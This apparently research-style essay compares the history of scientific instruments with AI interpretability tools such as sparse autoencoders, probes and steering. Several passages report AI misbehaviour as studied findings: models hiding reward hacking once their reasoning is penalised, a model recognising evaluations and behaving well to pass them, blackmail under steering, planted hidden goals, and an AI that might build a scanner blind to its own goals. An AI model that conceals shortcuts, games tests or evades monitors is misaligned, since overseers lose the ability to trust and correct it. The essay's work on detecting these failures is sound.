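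Ratti and Stoeger argue that the Human Genome Project, which published the full sequence of human DNA, mostly helped small laboratories pursue their own questions. In their view, the Cancer Genome Atlas, a catalogue of genetic changes in tumours, instead constrained which hypotheses laboratories pursued. But the Human Genome Project may have spread scientists' attention less widely than people hoped. In *Too many roads not taken* (2011), Edwards and colleagues reported that about three-quarters of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% that scientists had known about before the genome was mapped. They attributed this partly to a lack of good tools for studying the rest. The causation could also run the other way, with suppliers making tools for the proteins that scientists already care about.

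Low cost alone doesn't seem to decide whether a tool widens or narrows research. The Kinect was cheap, and the techniques for studying oncogenes were too by the mid-1980s. But the Kinect came without a theory about what to use it for, so people brought questions from their own fields, from archaeology to physical therapy. Cancer researchers got their techniques together with a theory, a list of genes and funders who wanted that kind of work. Economists have also found that cheaper access to research materials, such as genetically engineered mice, tends to bring in new people and new lines of work. A tool probably narrows research more when it works only where someone has already collected data, or when each result makes the next one on the same topic easier to get. These are reasonable guesses from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested them across many tools.

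### Whether the abandoned questions were better

Even a field that narrows may lose nothing, because the questions it drops may be worse than the ones it takes up. The National Cancer Institute cut its spending on chemotherapy research by about 30% in the six years to 1983, and its director said some of the work was no longer needed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have been right.

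Later results haven't settled the matter. In *The New Era in Cancer Research*, Harold Varmus, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the origin of oncogenes, conceded that discoveries about cancer genes had for many years seemed to do little for patients, but he thought this was changing. Trastuzumab, approved in 1998 for some breast cancers, and imatinib, approved in 2001 for a type of leukaemia, are good examples, since both act on the products of oncogenes. Sonnenschein and Soto are much more pessimistic in *Why is it that despite signed capitulations, the war on cancer is still on?* They trace the whole effort to a 1914 theory that cancer begins with mutations in a cell's DNA, and they object to the assumption that biologists can explain a disease from its smallest parts.

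The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York may have lost little when it moved its research from immunology to molecular biology in the 1980s. Drugs that release the immune system's own brakes have become a major treatment for several cancers since 2011, but immunologists needed the techniques of molecular biology too. Biologists found the gene for the first of these brakes, CTLA-4, in 1987 by cloning DNA. Without the new techniques, another decade of the older research might have produced very little.

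Researchers can't measure a loss without knowing what the abandoned questions would have yielded for the same money. Hao and colleagues can't say whether the topics missing from AI research were worth studying, and the Kinect data don't show what the newcomers would have done instead. The online game shows a loss only because its designers set the value of every option in advance.

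## What the accounts predict for AI safety, and where the comparison is weak

The accounts of older sciences predict different things about a young field with new tools. Researchers can already check some of these predictions, though nobody can say yet which questions AI safety researchers will regret dropping.

### Predictions for AI safety

| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
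|---|---|---|
| Dyson: new tools start most revolutions | Surprising findings cluster soon after a new tool appears | Surprises come at a steady rate over a tool's life, or theorists predicted most of the important findings |
| Galison: instruments, experiments and theories change at different times | Techniques outlive the theories behind them | Researchers usually drop a technique when they drop its theory |
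| Galison: detectors had separate traditions of proof | Standards of proof divide between striking cases and statistics | Groups with different tools accept the same kind of evidence |
| Hacking: agreement between unrelated instruments is a reason to believe them | Claims last when unrelated methods agree on them | Researchers overturn these claims as often as claims from a single method |
| Theory-first: researchers need a theory to know what their results mean | Findings pile up without settling basic questions, such as what a feature is | Researchers settle a basic question with tools alone |
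| Sociology of tools: scientists choose problems they can do | Topics follow convenience | Researchers stay with the questions they consider most important when a tool makes others easier |

These predictions are inferences from accounts of other sciences. Dyson was thinking of telescopes, and Kuhn died in 1996, before most AI safety research was done. A prediction might therefore fail because AI safety is a different kind of field, even if the account is right about the sciences it describes.

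Dyson's prediction is hard to test by counting surprises, because a popular new tool brings a burst of papers of every kind. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers with a tool in its first year, and ten contain a real surprise. In the third year they publish 20 papers, and two contain a surprise. The first year has more surprises only because more papers were published, which the sociologists would predict too. The rate is one in ten in both years, and it would have to fall as the tool ages to support Dyson. Someone also has to decide what counts as a surprise, ideally by asking researchers to guess each result in advance, since almost anything can seem obvious afterwards.

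The theory-first prediction needs a deadline, because a question still open after five years might be open because researchers lack a theory or because they need more time. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has produced exciting findings for well over a decade and that none have lasted. A theory-first philosopher would expect roughly that, but the article gives a different explanation: large networks are too complex for anyone to understand by starting from their smallest parts. Dyson and the theory-first philosophers could also both turn out to be right, if each new tool quickly produces many surprising findings that don't settle any open questions.

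Hacking's prediction has a selection problem. Researchers test a claim with several methods mainly when they think it matters, so those claims also get more scrutiny and more chances to fail. A fair test would compare claims that had received similar scrutiny. Galison's predictions assume separate groups of specialists, which much of interpretability doesn't have yet.

### How AI models differ from the objects of older sciences

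Researchers can read every number in a network exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out. This weakens Dyson's prediction, because the telescope and the microscope showed people things they couldn't otherwise see, and nothing in a network is hidden in that way. The same fact strengthens the theory-first prediction, since Jonas and Kording could also read everything in their chip and still didn't understand it.

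But exact readings don't rule out surprises. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given researchers no reason to expect this mistake. When they looked inside the model, they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, by working out what the parts do and then interfering with them. CLIP supports their conclusion, but it is only one example, and the model studied was much smaller than today's best.

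Software is also much easier to copy than a lens. An interpretability researcher can publish a software library and have users on other continents within hours. In 1676 Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, wrote to the Royal Society about tiny animals he had seen in water, and the Society asked for his methods so that others could confirm the observations. According to *The unseen world* (Lane, 2015), he never described his methods and instead sent testimonies from eight respectable gentlemen, including a minister and a barrister. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observations and failed, and Robert Hooke succeeded in 1677, on his third attempt.

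Fast copying gives everyone the convenient tool at once, which strengthens the predictions that surprises come early and that topics follow convenience. It weakens Hacking's prediction, because laboratories that download the same code share its bugs. If ten groups run the same library and agree, they have only repeated one method. Hooke's agreement with Leeuwenhoek was better evidence because Hooke had to build his own microscope.

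A more awkward difference is that companies replace their models within months, while a biologist's cells stay much the same for a whole career. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any of the current models, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test that measures it didn't exist yet. Findings can also go out of date. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An earlier measurement of how often models cheat could have been accurate and still be useless as a guide to the new ones.

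This makes Hacking's prediction ambiguous, because a claim can stop applying without having been wrong. Researchers would have to ask separately whether the claim still holds for the old model and whether it also holds for the new one. Galison's prediction about techniques becomes more likely, since a technique is often the only thing a researcher can take from one model to the next.

Companies also own the strongest models and decide who may examine them, whereas astronomers may have to wait for a telescope but study objects that nobody owns. This control strengthens the prediction that researchers will choose topics that are convenient to study.

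### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Particle physicists wanted to discover things. AI safety researchers do too, but they also want assurance, meaning good grounds for believing that a model won't do serious harm. Discovery is often easier than assurance. Anderson needed only a few good tracks to show that positrons exist, whereas researchers can't show that a model never deceives anyone, however many clean scans they collect.

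Tests can at least put a limit on how often a model fails. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 0.05 means a model with this failure rate would pass all n tests only 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean tests, p is about one in a thousand. If people then give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

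Kästner and Crook think interpretability can help because developers can't test every possible input. If developers know how the parts of a model work together, they can anticipate what it will do in new situations, as researchers did with written labels and CLIP. AI Frontiers takes nearly the opposite view. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation that a person can grasp has to leave out almost all of that, including rare cases, where the risks often are.

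Each argument seems right about a different use. A short explanation can reveal a particular weakness, which a developer can then fix, but it can't show that there are no others. So even if Dyson's prediction comes true and every new tool brings surprising findings, developers could still be unable to certify a model as safe. The need for assurance also strengthens Galison's prediction that standards of proof will divide, because researchers can warn of a danger with one striking case but need statistics to rule it out. In particle physics the division followed the type of detector, but in AI safety it might depend more on what a researcher is trying to prove.

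### From the first microscopes to cell theory

Biologists had microscopes for a very long time before they had cell theory, the idea that all living things consist of cells or of things that cells make. Mazzarello, in *A unifying concept*, puts the delay after the first observations at two centuries, and adds that biologists found it even harder to accept that nerves consist of cells. Theodor Schwann published the theory in 1839, but the length of the delay depends on when we start counting:

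| Starting point | Years until 1839 |
|---|---|
| The Janssens' microscope, about 1590 | About 250 |
| Hooke's drawings of "cells" in cork, 1665 | 174 |
| The Royal Society's publication of Leeuwenhoek's letter, 1677 | 162 |
| Jan Purkyně's new microscope, 1832 | 7 |

The last figure is so much smaller because Purkyně, a Czech anatomist, had much better lenses. A simple lens bends each colour of light by a different amount, and Hooke's microscope used several. *Antonie van Leeuwenhoek and the dawn of microscopic observation* describes the resulting blurred edges and coloured fringes, at a magnification of only 30 to 50 times. *From Animaculum to single molecules* (Wollman, Nudd and colleagues, 2015) explains that in the eighteenth century Chester Moore Hall joined two kinds of glass so that the colours came to a focus together. Purkyně bought a microscope with lenses of this kind. According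 to the encyclopedia entry *Biology*, he began to examine animal tissues systematically and noticed that their cells resembled those of plants. His collaborator Gabriel Valentin found that both kinds of cell had nuclei.

Leeuwenhoek had a lens sharp enough to show most animal cells about 150 years before cell theory. This complicates the evidence above, which suggests that the theory arrived soon after a decent instrument, as Dyson would expect. Leeuwenhoek's microscopes used a single tiny lens, which avoided much of the distortion. In 1981 Brian Ford found some of Leeuwenhoek's specimens in the Royal Society's library, and he later photographed them through one of the surviving microscopes. It showed details smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and most animal cells are at least ten times that size.

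Other people couldn't easily use Leeuwenhoek's single-lens microscope. Hooke admitted that single lenses gave a clearer image but said they strained his eyes, and most microscopists preferred the blurrier compound microscope. Leeuwenhoek told the philosopher Leibniz that he saw little use in a school for lens grinders, since not one man in a thousand was capable of such work. Microscopists also damaged their own reputation by reporting that they had seen little men crouching in semen. In the 1750s the taxonomist Carl Linnaeus put all microbes in a single group called *Chaos*. Lane says that biologists forgot most of Leeuwenhoek's discoveries and made them again in the nineteenth century, when they could interpret them using cell theory.

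The delay had at least two causes. For much of the time few people had a good microscope, and those who did had no theory to connect what they saw in pond water, cork and blood. Free software removes most of the first cause but does little about the second. The history doesn't show how long a theory would have taken to develop if everyone had owned one of Leeuwenhoek's lenses from the start.

### Whether AI can shorten the delay

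AI safety researchers may have much less time than the microscopists did. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They date its arrival to roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

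These forecasts have changed a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an earlier milestone, full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

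A group that changes its mind so sharply in three months could do so again, and METR's own range was 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence is also mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was taking over some parts of it. But the forecasts could be somewhat wrong and still be a problem for interpretability. In April 2025, Amodei bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means some time between 2030 and 2035. Even if superhuman AI researchers arrive two years later than Lifland and colleagues expect, they will still come before most of that period.

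AI could also speed up interpretability, and to some extent already does. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and used an AI system to work out what they mean, which would have taken people far too long. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so researchers will have to automate much of this work.

How much time this saves depends on the parts that AI doesn't speed up, as in Amdahl's law for computer chips. Suppose that without AI, a reliable scan would take five years of building tools and running experiments and five years of checking and interpreting results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to five and a half. Making it a thousand times faster would save less than another six months. Software companies may already have this problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The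 Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study of AI coding agents. The study found that people had to spend so long reviewing the extra code that they didn't finish more software.

A superhuman AI researcher could presumably do the checking and theorising too, which might shorten the whole ten years, but AI would also speed up the development of new models. Suppose that, at the old pace, interpretability needs ten more years of work and dangerous models need five. If AI doubles the speed of both, interpretability takes five years and dangerous models take two and a half, so interpretability still arrives too late. AI helps with this problem only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up model development, or if companies slow model development down.

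Researchers may also have reason to distrust a tool for inspecting AI systems if an AI system built it. Leeuwenhoek's critics had reason to doubt his microscope, but they didn't have to worry that the organisms he saw through it had made it. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to give it the goals they intend. If it had other goals, it might build a scanner that failed to detect them. Researchers could test the scanner on models with deliberately planted flaws, but they would need to keep the design of those tests from the AI that built the scanner.

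### When training changes what an instrument shows

The last difference is that an AI model can change in response to an instrument if its developers use the readings in training. This is the hardest difference to find a parallel for in the older sciences, since a cell doesn't change to suit a biologist's theory about it.

The clearest evidence concerns written reasoning. Many models now write out their steps before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs of bad behaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't want, such as editing a test instead of fixing the program that failed it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls these written steps a boon for safety researchers, though they can be misleading.

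*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng, the run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released, and the 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

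Anyone who had counted only those words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, it would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. Even a better monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would therefore have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start. This estimate is rough because it relies on signs of shortcuts rather than confirmed ones.

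The model doesn't need to want to hide anything for this to happen. Training makes behaviour more common when it scores well. In an invented example, honest work earns 0.6 points on average and a shortcut earns 1, but mentioning the shortcut costs 0.5:

| Behaviour | Score with a penalty on the reasoning | Score with a penalty on the shortcut itself |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
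| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If developers penalise a model when its reasoning reveals a shortcut, taking the shortcut without mentioning it scores best, so training makes this more common. Penalising the shortcut itself would make honest work score best, but developers can do this only if they can detect shortcuts without reading the reasoning. If they could do that reliably, they would hardly need to read the reasoning.

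Google's result is fairly convincing because in a similar run, where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, words about shortcuts stayed at roughly the same level throughout. Nanninga's experiments on mesosomes were convincing because they also included a comparison. Google's result still comes from one small run, but OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect earlier. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes their finding that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more accurately than watching only its actions, and that training directly on the reasoning can quickly lead models to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. Anthropic has trained against its models' reasoning by accident more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could inherit the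 habit of hiding their intentions if they learn from the reasoning of affected models, though it also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading reasoning.

Malaria testing is a close precedent. Most rapid malaria tests detect a protein called HRP2, and some malaria parasites lack the genes for it. The tests miss these parasites, so patients go untreated and the parasites spread. Eritrea switched to a different kind of test in 2016 after finding many such infections. Testing blood doesn't change the parasites, but treating only patients who test positive favours parasites that the test can't detect. Similarly, researchers can read a model's reasoning without changing the model, as long as nobody trains it on what they find. Using the findings indirectly still carries some risk. If a company discards every model that a monitor flags and trains new ones until one passes,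 it is also selecting for models whose faults the monitor can't detect.

The possibility that training can remove the evidence an instrument relies on weakens Hacking's prediction most. He wanted instruments that depend on unrelated physical processes, but for AI that isn't enough. Two monitors with entirely different designs could both wrongly classify a model's reasoning as clean because training had removed the evidence. Researchers also need to know which instruments the developers have trained against, and outsiders usually have to rely on what the company tells them. The same possibility complicates Dyson's prediction. If a tool finds less as it ages, the easy discoveries may already have been made, or training may have made the remaining problems harder for that tool to detect.

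Developers can also make an instrument stop working by changing how models think. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. The comparison with biology is weak here because biologists have not had to worry that the cells they study are redesigned to work better and become harder to observe as a result.

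A theory of how training changes a model might eventually let researchers correct for the distortion. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and describes tests of it on several models and training methods. Thomson and Joule corrected the air thermometer in a similar way, but their corrections were small. In Google's run, the share of silent shortcuts more than tripled, so researchers correcting for that will need at least one shortcut-detection method that training hasn't affected.

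## What interpretability tools have led researchers to study and find

Interpretability is a good first test of these predictions because its researchers have shared tools for several years and have changed their minds about the most popular one. From late 2023, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, which they hoped would split a model's activations into more meaningful parts than its neurons. By the end of 2026, several groups had returned to studying neurons.

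### What the libraries make easy

TransformerLens and NNsight are best suited to experiments in which a researcher changes one thing inside a model and looks at the next word it predicts. In activation patching, a common example, the researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and stores its activations, then runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum and copies in the stored activations from one layer. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations must have contained information about the city.

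A beginner can do this kind of work in days. *Do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project that took about 20 hours over eight days, done for an application to a research training programme. The applicant used TransformerLens to alter neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and concluded that sparse autoencoders were helpful but not strictly necessary for explaining some of the model's behaviour.

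The website Neuronpedia requires no code. Visitors type a sentence, see which components of a model respond, and read descriptions of them. Tool makers also use the site to reach other researchers. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced a better way of translating a model's intermediate activations into words, and released the code with a Neuronpedia demonstration on an open model from Alibaba.

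Other experiments are still hard. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long written reasoning, and agents that use tools over many steps. Patching works well when two prompts match almost word for word. But two runs of an agent soon diverge because the model picks each word partly at random, and then it's unclear which activations to swap. If the agenda claim is right, we would expect researchers to study single answers more than long tasks, even though long tasks probably matter more for safety.

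Researchers also keep studying the same few models. At first they mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the Pythia models, which a non-profit group trained for research. Later they also used Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) was still analyzing GPT-2 in November 2026. Google DeepMind's researchers consider GPT-2 so far from today's best models that a project on it needs an unusually good justification.

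Nobody seems to have counted which models and methods interpretability papers use, so the claim that tools shape what researchers study hasn't been measured in this field. One way to test it would be to copy the Kinect study and compare papers on Gemma 2, before and after Google released ready-made autoencoders for it, with papers on similar open models that had none. A list of popular models wouldn't be enough, since researchers might choose Gemma 2 because it is good or because it fits on a cheap GPU.

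### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for language models because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces reports of this back to 2013, when one team found that neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020 another team found that the neurons it examined in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

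The leading explanation was superposition, in which concepts share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat," 1 and 3 "chair," and 2 and 3 "bread." Three neurons give only three pairs, but 512 neurons give 130,816. If models work this way, researchers need a tool that finds the combinations, because neuron 1 fires for both cats and chairs and can't distinguish them on its own.

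### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts, which researchers train on activations recorded from one place in a model. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, which gives the strength of each component, or feature:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = Vf + c

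W and V are grids of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the features, so training favours using few of them. The researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters. Each feature's decoder weights give its direction, and researchers usually fix the length of that direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by combining tiny strengths with huge weights.

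In an invented example with two neurons and three features, feature A has direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activations are 3 and 4, and λ is 0.1. Several explanations are possible:

| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3, B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
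| C at 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Using C alone at strength 5 has the smallest penalty of these. An encoder can do this by giving C two weights of 2.5 and a constant of −12.5, which makes its strength 2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 4 − 12.5 = 5. If A has weights of 1 and −0.75 and no constant, its strength is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, and similar weights keep B at zero.

Training selects C because it lowers the loss, whether or not the model uses C. Suppose the first neuron represents "red" and the second represents "ball." If the training text mentions red balls often enough, the autoencoder may learn a "red ball" feature, even though the model treats the two ideas separately. The feature would look sensible to anyone who read the sentences that activate it. So a low loss shows that an autoencoder describes the activations compactly, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the parts the model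 computes with.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, October 2023) reported the first widely noticed results. Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into thousands of features. The neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things, such as academic citations and Korean text, but many of the features seemed to have one meaning, including one for "God." By May 2024 Anthropic had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, though Anthropic had trained the autoencoders only on text.

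Other groups followed quickly. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to train autoencoders on larger models and to study the autoencoders themselves. That summer it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Outsiders could now skip training their own autoencoders, the most expensive step, and browse the features on Neuronpedia. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

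Research on sparse autoencoders looks a lot like the standardised package that cancer researchers adopted in the 1980s. Superposition was the theory, autoencoders were the technique, and Gemma Scope supplied ready-made autoencoders, much as cancer researchers could order enzymes by mail. Researchers could also show progress easily, by inventing a variant with a lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. Google DeepMind's researchers later decided that they had learned little from this measure, because a perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but nobody knew how much a slight improvement to an imperfect one mattered.

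### Tests against simpler methods

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, tested whether autoencoders could help detect prompts in which a user intends harm, even if the user disguises the request with a jailbreak the detector has never seen. The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using examples labelled harmful or harmless.

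Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to have an advantage on new jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses thousands of activations. They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, training probes on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

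| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | Nearly perfect, even on the new prompts |
| Probe on one feature | Couldn't fit the training examples |
| Probe on about 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on new ones |
| Feature probes after further training of the autoencoder on chats | Closed about half the gap with the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Significantly worse than the linear probe on the originals |

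The last row is the most informative because it uses the same kind of probe as the first. The main difference is that the activations have passed through the autoencoder, so the autoencoder must have lost some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the features caused the problem or the model has no single concept of harmful intent, but the autoencoder was unsuitable for this task in either case.

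The researchers did find one use for the features, which revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the main test. The correction may have helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using many classification tasks instead of one. They chose conditions in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should help, such as few labelled examples or some wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they say that they "really wanted SAEs to win." SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers looked harder for a strong simple method. They also point out that earlier successes, such as removing bias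 from a classifier, each concerned a single example, and that researchers had compared them with simpler methods with varying rigour.

### Autoencoders on random networks

A tool can perform worse than a simpler one and still show something real, as early telescopes did. Tests of whether sparse autoencoders produce artefacts are more worrying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments on language models with random weights, in which autoencoders found features that looked about as interpretable as those of trained models. The standard overall scores often couldn't distinguish the random models from the trained ones.

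The features may come from the text, as with the film-review classifier. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so an autoencoder can still produce a neat "Paris" feature. A list of sensible-looking features is therefore very weak evidence of learned computation. The result doesn't show that all features are artefacts, since the experimenters found some in trained models that clearly came from learned computation.

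Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by making artificial data whose true features they knew. Their autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. Artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, but the comparison on real models avoids this problem.

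Neuroscientists once gave many research groups the same brain-imaging dataset and the same question, and the groups reached different results. Interpretability researchers could easily run the same test, since everyone can download the same model and autoencoders. If ten groups independently agreed on what a feature meant, that would rule out some careless labelling, but not an artefact in the autoencoder they all shared.

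### Steering as a test of what is real

Researchers have another way to check a feature, which is to use it. In steering, they add a direction v to the model's activations while it runs:

new activations = old activations + αv

The number α sets how strongly the direction v is added, and a negative α subtracts it. If v is labelled "talking about bridges" and adding it makes the model bring up bridges, the label looks much more believable. Hacking used similar reasoning when he argued that electrons are real because physicists can spray them.

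The most useful example so far comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its release in 2025, the model showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team got its best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

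Google DeepMind's researchers think that this worked, but they note in a footnote that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it made the model act badly in a way it otherwise never would. Other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike the successful one, did not make it resort to blackmail. Two directions can therefore both pass as "awareness of being tested" and have different effects. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing that the researcher has labelled it correctly.

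Korznikov and colleagues found that their partly random autoencoders also did about as well as ordinary ones at changing a model's behaviour. So steering, like any other measurement, needs a control, in this case a direction that shouldn't work. Steering results are also more convincing when the researcher predicts a specific effect in advance. For example, some researchers proposed that models refuse harmful requests because of one direction in their activations. They predicted that removing this direction would make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it did.

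### What autoencoders are still good for

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly say that the practical evaluations tested them on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what the researcher already has in mind, while an autoencoder needs no labels and may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind's researchers stopped prioritising autoencoders but still call them a powerful tool for this kind of discovery.

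One example is a project on why language models hallucinate. The researchers found some features that were active when the model could recall facts about a person or place, and others that were active when it couldn't. Steering with these features made the model give made-up answers about unknown people, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Nobody had set out to find these features, so this is a small case of the tool-driven discovery Dyson described.

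Autoencoders also helped in a test of the kind Amodei describes, in which teams looked for a hidden goal that Anthropic researchers had planted in a model. But the teams also had the training data, and a small part of it was obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that some of the solutions were essentially an elaborate text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

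Autoencoders have also continued to develop. Google DeepMind's essay mentions a study in which their features detected personal information better than other methods did, except when the text was all in English. Although some of its researchers no longer considered autoencoders a priority, the company announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after publishing the essay and still supplies autoencoders to other researchers.

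Newer tools still use autoencoders but no longer produce a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the auditors confirmed this by other methods.

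The tool's training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, and the part that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model under inspection. A description is much easier to read than a list of 34 million features, but readers may also believe it too readily.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified a mistake in earlier comparisons. To show that neurons were worse than autoencoder features, researchers had often measured a whole layer's output after the model had mixed the neurons' activations together, so the measurements did not isolate individual neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before the mixing.

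They tested this on grammar. Given "The athlete that the managers like," a model should continue with "does" and not "do." They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could produce the right verb alone. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

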